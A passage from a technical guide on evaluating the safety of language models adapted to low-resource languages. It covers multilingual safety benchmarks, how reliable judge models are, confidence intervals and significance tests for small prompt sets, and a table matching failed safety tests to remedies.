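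Regional test sets are more detailed. TukaBench has 986 prompts per language in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and Xhosa, and includes harmless requests. It also has prompts that mix each language except Xhosa with English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) pairs literal translations with local versions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Other sets cover a single language, such as *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026).

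*IndicSafe* (2026) reports that safety verdicts on the same prompt agreed across 12 South Asian languages in only 12.8% of cases. If that means all 12 verdicts matched, only a 16% chance of an unusual verdict in each language would produce a similar figure, assuming independent errors, since 0.84¹² is about 0.12.

### How far to trust a judge model

A judge model can agree with people most of the time and still miss most of the harm. Suppose fluent speakers mark 6 of 200 answers as harmful, and the judge also marks 6, but only one answer is on both lists. The two disagree on 10 answers, so they agree on 95%, yet the judge has missed five of the six harmful answers. Chance-corrected measures expose this. Cohen's kappa is

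$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Here $p_e=0.97^2+0.03^2\approx0.942$, so $\kappa$ is about 0.14, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judge models in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight of them never compared the judge with people or reference answers, and some others did so only in English. The review cites a study of 25 languages in which the judges' consistency, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged about 0.3 and was lowest in low-resource languages. The study didn't measure whether the judges were right, but an inconsistent judge must sometimes be wrong.

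In the institutes' exercise, the judge disagreed with the human verdict on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Japanese and Mandarin have plenty of training text, so a shortage of it does not fully explain the disagreements. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model gave a warning followed by harmful details, and the judge passed the answer because of the warning. In Farsi, the judge also missed refusals that did not come at the start of the answer, which would hide over-refusal.

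Translating answers into English before judging also changes the result. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), the verdicts on original and translated answers agreed between 72.4% and 90.1% of the time. The clear shifts were in Igbo and Swahili, where translated answers were labelled harmful more often. A second judge from another company marked fewer answers as harmful in every language. *Command A* (2025) translated answers first only for languages where this worked better on a development set.

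Specialist subjects are even harder for LLM judges. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same answers in six languages and measured each judge's consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected score. Alpha for safety verdicts ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 on violence and crime. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 on automated decisions and regulated advice such as finance, excluding one judge that gave every answer the same verdict. The judge with the lowest score had given matching verdicts 98.7% of the time. A team that has adapted a model to medicine, law or finance therefore needs specialists to read the answers.

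A practical check has four steps.

1. Have two fluent speakers label every answer that the judge marked harmful and a random sample of those it passed, with a third settling disagreements.
2. Count how many harmful answers the judge missed, and calculate kappa separately for each language.
3. Try the judge on the original answers and on English translations, and keep whichever matches the speakers better.
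4. Correct the unsafe rate for the misses.

For example, suppose the judge marks 4 of 200 answers harmful, and the speakers agree. They then read 100 of the other 196 and find 3 more. The estimated total is 4 + 196 × 0.03, or about 10 harmful answers, which gives an unsafe rate of about 5%, compared with 2% from the judge's count alone. Because the speakers read only about half of the answers that the judge passed, the number of misses could be anywhere from 3 to about 13.

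### What 200 prompts can show

Even with a perfect judge, 200 prompts are only a sample of what users might ask. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ prompts, the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

If 4 of 200 answers are unsafe, the observed rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. The test plan allows at most three unsafe answers because three give an upper limit of 4.3%. Even with no unsafe answers, the upper limit is 1.9%.

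That rule often rejects good models. A model with a true unsafe rate of 2% would pass, with three or fewer unsafe answers in 200, only 43% of the time. With 600 prompts, up to 19 unsafe answers keep the upper end of the confidence interval below 5%, and the same model would pass about 98% of the time. A team can start with 200 prompts and add 400 in any category with between 4 and 10 unsafe answers, provided it sets this rule before testing and counts all 600 answers.

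Comparing two models takes a different calculation. With $\bar p$ as the unsafe rate of both models combined,

$$z=\frac{\hat p_1-\hat p_2}{\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}}$$

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The Traditional Chinese results of Huang and colleagues provide two examples. On insult prompts, the model with only the chat vector gave 27 unsafe answers and the further-pretrained chat model 26. Here $z$ is 0.15, so the test found no difference. On crime prompts, the counts were 16 and 29, and $z$ is about 2.1. That result is borderline, and weaker than it looks because the study compared seven categories. Allowing for seven comparisons raises the threshold to about 2.7.

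Saving the verdict on each prompt makes the comparison more precise. Both models answered the same prompts, so only prompts on which their verdicts differ help show which model is safer. If $b$ prompts drew an unsafe answer from the first model alone and $c$ from the second alone, McNemar's test uses $z=(c-b)/\sqrt{b+c}$. The published totals for crime prompts, 16 failures for the first model and 29 for the second, don't show how many prompts both models failed. If the second model also failed all 16 prompts that the first model failed, then $b=0$, $c=13$ and $z=3.6$, which is strong evidence of a difference. If the two sets of failures did not overlap, then $b=16$, $c=29$ and $z=1.9$.

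### From a failed test to a remedy

A team should not release the model in any language where harmful answers exceed the limit. It might accept some replies in English or excessive refusals in a small trial with informed users.

| Failed test | Check first | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers in English and the target language | Whether the donor refuses the same requests in English | If it does, raise the strength or add a safety vector; if not, choose another donor |
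| Harmful answers only in the target language | Whether the donor refuses them there | Safety training in the target language, especially if the donor does not refuse |
| Harmful answers only to mixed-language requests | Whether the two languages pass separately | Add mixed-language requests to the safety training |
| Harmful answers about the new subject | Whether the donor knew the material | Strengthen the refusal direction, then train on examples written with specialists |
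| Refusal of harmless requests | Whether fluent speakers agree that the requests are harmless | Reduce the safety vector or the merged safety change; train on more harmless lookalikes |
| Replies in the wrong language | The strength and the system prompt | Lower the strength, or fine-tune in the target language first |
| Answers that never end | The stop tokens; in a mixture-of-experts model, the routing | Correct the settings, or lower the strength of the last change that introduced the fault |
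| Lost instructions in conversations or system prompts | The chat template and its marker rows | Copy them from the donor; if they are correct, raise the strength |
| High success rate for adversarial prompts alone | The donor's rate on the same prompts | Safety training that includes such prompts, a filter on inputs and outputs, or a restricted release |

Each remedy can cause a different failure, so after applying one, the team should rerun the whole test plan with new prompts, not just the test that failed.
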